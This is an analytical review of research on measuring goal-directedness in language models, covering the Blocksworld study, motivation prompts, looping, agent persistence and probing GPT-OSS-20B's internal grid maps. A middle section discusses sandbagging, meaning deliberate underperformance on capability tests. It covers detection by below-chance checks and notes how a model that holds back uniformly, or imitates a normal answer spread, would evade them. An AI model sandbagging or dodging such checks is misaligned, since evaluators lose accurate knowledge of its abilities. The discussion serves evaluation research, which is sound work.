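The rock has no capability, so its actual return equals its return at full capability. Both are 10 below the random return, so the ratio of the two differences is 1, a perfect score. A tester can avoid this by giving a score only when the return at full capability is clearly above the random return, and by publishing all three returns.

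### Inferring capability from subtasks

Everitt and colleagues applied the definition in Blocksworld, a text environment in which a language model measures and stacks blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model can measure as often as it likes, and the prompt explains that repeated measurements help. There were four main tasks:

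- Information Gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
- Plan and Execute: choose such a division and build it, while the environment randomly changes 20% of the actions and adds irrelevant Wikipedia text to 20% of its replies.
- Combined Task: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

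Separate subtasks tested whether a model could estimate one block's height, list the possible divisions, evaluate a division, select the best one and build a division it was given. A simulation then combined these results to predict performance on the whole task.

For Information Gathering, the simulation adds errors from the model's own height estimates to the true heights and picks the two blocks that then look tallest. Suppose three blocks measure 9.0, 8.0 and 7.5 cm, and the errors are 0, −0.4 and +0.3 cm. The blocks appear to measure 9.0, 7.6 and 7.8 cm, so the simulated model stacks the first and third and gets 16.5 cm instead of 17. The average over 10,000 simulations is the return at full capability. A model that measures badly can therefore still get a score of 1. A commenter on *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, asked how this could work for a task with only one subtask.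 The simulation handles this by assuming that the model compares its estimates and stacks the blocks without error.

A program that always stacks block *a* on block *b* earns the random return on Information Gathering, because the labels are unrelated to the heights. On Cognitive Effort, a constant policy can do much better than random. Four blocks can form two towers in seven ways, four of which leave one block alone. The lower tower averages 7.5 cm when it is a single block, 13.8 cm for an arbitrary split into pairs and 14.5 cm for the best split. A uniform random choice among the seven averages 10.2 cm. A capable model that always answers "*a* and *b*, *c* and *d*", whatever the heights, would score (13.8 − 10.2)/(14.5 − 10.2) = 0.84. Subtracting the return of the best constant policy instead of the random return would lower this score to 0.

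### What the models did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. They also excluded runs that were unfinished after about 100 steps. This may overstate the weaker models' goal-directedness, since failing to finish can itself be a sign of weak goal-directedness.

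Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built suboptimal towers without taking them. The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain such lapses, because the Gemini models generally did better when they worked through the same subtasks one by one in a single conversation than when they did the full task. Gemini 1.5 Flash was sometimes an exception.

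The score is not very sensitive to this kind of shortcut. By a rough calculation for three blocks, measuring each once and stacking the two that look tallest gives about 90% of the improvement over random choice that knowing the exact heights would allow. This may partly explain why *GDM paper* calls the measure mostly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%. The number of measurements shows the change in behaviour more clearly.

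The goal-directedness score differed from task performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers but no better than the other models at Plan and Execute, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on Plan and Execute, but no more than expected from their subtask results, so their scores were very high.

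The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. A stable order shows that the measure is reliable, but a model that is bad at combining steps would also score low on every task, however goal-directed it was. The transcripts weaken this objection somewhat, because the models nearly always had the right general approach. On three of the tasks, though, they needed a hint that their first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best.

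Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its performance on Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of the return predicted from its capabilities.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Discouraging prompts reliably reduced effort and quality, as rated by another language model, while encouraging ones, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects. The effect of the discouraging prompts is hard to interpret because one of them included "there is no point in trying hard", which an obedient model might treat as an instruction.

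Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated with the quality of the work at 0.33 to 0.41. The ratings don't separate willingness from ability either, since models that rated their mastery of a task higher also tended to report more motivation for it. The models gave low motivation ratings to repetitive tasks such as counting to a billion, which they couldn't have finished anyway.

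### Loops that look like persistence

Everitt and colleagues also used the number of measurements in the height-estimation subtask as a separate measure of goal-directedness. They modelled it on psychological tests in which people can stop at any time and each further step is worth less than the one before. But the weaker language models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, and a program that always outputs "measure *a*" would get the highest possible score on this test.

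The study therefore reports medians. If nine runs take three measurements each and a tenth loops for 100, the mean is 12.7 but the median is 3. The median number of measurements ranked the models in much the same order as the main tasks did, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the means showed much less of a pattern. Looping still inflates the median if a model does it in most of its runs.

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by whether the behaviour depends on the value of its outcome. To apply this idea to a model that keeps measuring a height, a tester could make the measuring tool return the same reading every time. A model that measures in order to learn the height should soon stop, while one caught in a loop would continue.

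### When the capability estimate is wrong

The measure works only if the subtasks reveal what the model can do. Everitt and colleagues plausibly assume that a short subtask needs less motivation than a long task, but it still needs some. In the example with returns of 10, 13 and 16, if the model achieved only 80% of its possible improvement over random on the subtasks, the tester would estimate its full capability at 14.8 instead of 16, and the score would rise from 0.5 to 3/4.8 ≈ 0.63. A model that holds back equally on the subtasks and the main task would score 1.

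Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on capability tests, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies how to detect it. *GDM paper* suggests that unexpectedly low goal-directedness during an evaluation could be a warning sign. Checking for this would catch a model that does well on the subtasks and badly on the main task, but not one that does equally badly on both.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tries a check that neuropsychologists use on people who may be exaggerating their symptoms. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right by guessing, and will get 16 or fewer only about 2% of the time. A score far below chance suggests that the person is deliberately avoiding the right answers, as the mouse does when it always runs away from the cheese.

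When told to underperform, however, the study's small language models tended to favour certain positions in the list instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes the same behaviour in Llama-3-8B. If the right answers are evenly spread, a model that always picks the first option gets 25% and passes the below-chance check. A capable model's lopsided choice of letters can reveal this position-biased policy, although a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers, and a weak model may favour one position without intending to underperform.

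Another approach is to use questions so easy that ability hardly matters. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, do this for propensities such as risk aversion. More capability never hurts in their model, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. Up to a scaling factor, the probability that a system with propensity *θ* succeeds on a question is

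$$\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big),$$

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *a* sets its steepness, and success is likely when *θ* lies between $b_l$ and $b_u$. For example, a system that slightly prefers red may still choose a blue pot containing $200 over a red one containing $100, but fail when the blue pot contains only $101.

Adding propensities to capabilities slightly improved predictions of success on unfamiliar benchmarks, raising the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure by 0.019. It did not significantly improve predictions on familiar benchmarks. The formula also has no term for guessing. A uniform random policy gets a third of the three-option questions right whatever its propensity, so any propensity fitted to its answers would be meaningless.

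Even with a perfect capability estimate, the Blocksworld score would measure only how the model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that takes one measurement because its developers trained it to finish quickly may be pursuing that other goal very effectively. The method also needs tasks that break down into subtasks whose results predict performance on the whole task, which excludes much of the work people want agents to do.

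### Evidence from newer models

The Blocksworld models are now well over a year old. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2026) provides related evidence on newer ones. It compares runs of the same model on the same task, so it doesn't need subtasks. The analysis covers 665 runs by seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 36 research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agents ended 66% of the runs themselves, typically after using about a third of the time budget.

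To see whether these agents could have done better, Zheng and colleagues looked at other runs of the same model that had a similar score when these agents stopped, but kept going. Those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average by the deadline. This suggests that the agents that stopped had unused capability, though nobody tested whether those same agents would have improved by continuing. They may also have believed they were done, since about 87% of them ended by claiming the work was complete. Agents checked the clock in only 10% of all runs.

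Persistence and productivity gave different rankings. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 ranked sixth and seventh for improvement per hour allowed, but first and second for improvement per hour worked. Early progress is usually fastest, so measuring per hour worked favours models that stop early, but these two still ranked first and third when the comparison covered the same early part of every run. An agent that resubmits the same file until the deadline would have perfect persistence and no productivity, so testers need to measure both.

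### Adding evidence from inside the model

For the behavioural tests in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square, one step at a time. The model could see the whole grid, so it didn't have to explore or remember anything. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and the team compared each move with the best available ones.

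The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in mazes. The random baseline also varies, because two of the four moves are optimal on an open floor when the goal lies diagonally across it. A uniform random policy would therefore choose an optimal move half the time there, compared with about a quarter of the time in a maze.

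Arghal and colleagues then rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on a particular layout. As with reworded questions, constant and uniform random policies would also pass this test if starts and goals are spread evenly, so the result is informative only because the model was also accurate.

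Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having. A measure based only on the stated goal would record these detours as errors without showing what attracted the model.

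For the internal evidence, they trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. A small neural network labelled 70–76% of squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe on 11 × 11 grids. The network usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

They used these reconstructed maps to examine the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The probes' main contribution is to help distinguish an agent that wants something else from one that is mistaken about where the goal is, since either may walk towards the wrong square.

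But the 57.9% needs a baseline. A map unrelated to the model's beliefs would also make a quarter to a half of all moves look optimal, because one or two of the four directions are usually optimal. The model's moves also matched the real grid (about 87%) better than the reconstructed one (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe's uncertainty about exact positions, and the match improved when they allowed up to ten candidate positions. But a random policy's match would improve too, because more moves count as optimal when there are more possible goals.

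A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Independent random guesses would do so 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. If the agent repeats its previous move 70% of the time, picking one direction at random and predicting it for all five moves would be right 0.25 × 0.7⁴ = 6% of the time. The first-move results are therefore stronger evidence of planning than the results for longer sequences.

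The team had also hoped to test grids that the agent could only partly see. On these grids, GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and heading into known dead ends, and so did the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking. The researchers set the grids aside because they couldn't tell whether this behavior came from a lack of capability or a lack of goal-directedness.

### Whether behaviour or mechanism can settle the question

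Rajcic and Søgaard doubt both kinds of evidence, but they grant that conditioning on capability could in theory help with some odd cases, such as a stone that supposedly wants cheese. The stone's score under the formula used by Everitt and colleagues depends on the baseline. If the random policy is as immobile as the stone, the score is 0/0, which is undefined. If the random policy can move and sometimes finds the cheese, the stone scores 1, like the rock in the table above.

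They object to looking for goals inside a system for two reasons. First, systems can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Second, a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow may reliably find cheese without representing cheese internally. They also cite research on real mice whose brain activity tracked progress through a task, which suggests that an agent need not represent a specific goal to reach it.

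The first objection has limited force against Arghal and colleagues, who trained and tested their probes on one model and didn't claim they would work on others. The second is more serious because the probes recover the goal square's location, which is already in the prompt, and a model could represent that location without trying to reach it. A useful null test would be to tell the model to always move up, whatever it sees, and run the same probes. If they still recovered the goal's location, then recovering it could not by itself be evidence that a model is pursuing the goal.

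Changing the internal representation and observing the model's behaviour would be a more direct test. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the model's activity with its activity on a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. Replacing every layer at the grid text is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about which internal representation guides the choice. They acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between the maps they decoded and the model's behaviour.

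Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if their assumptions are explicit. The simulations they prefer would show what a system does under many conditions, which matters most to someone deciding whether to deploy it. But simulations would not show whether a failure came from inability, a false belief or a different goal. A developer needs to know which before trying to fix it.
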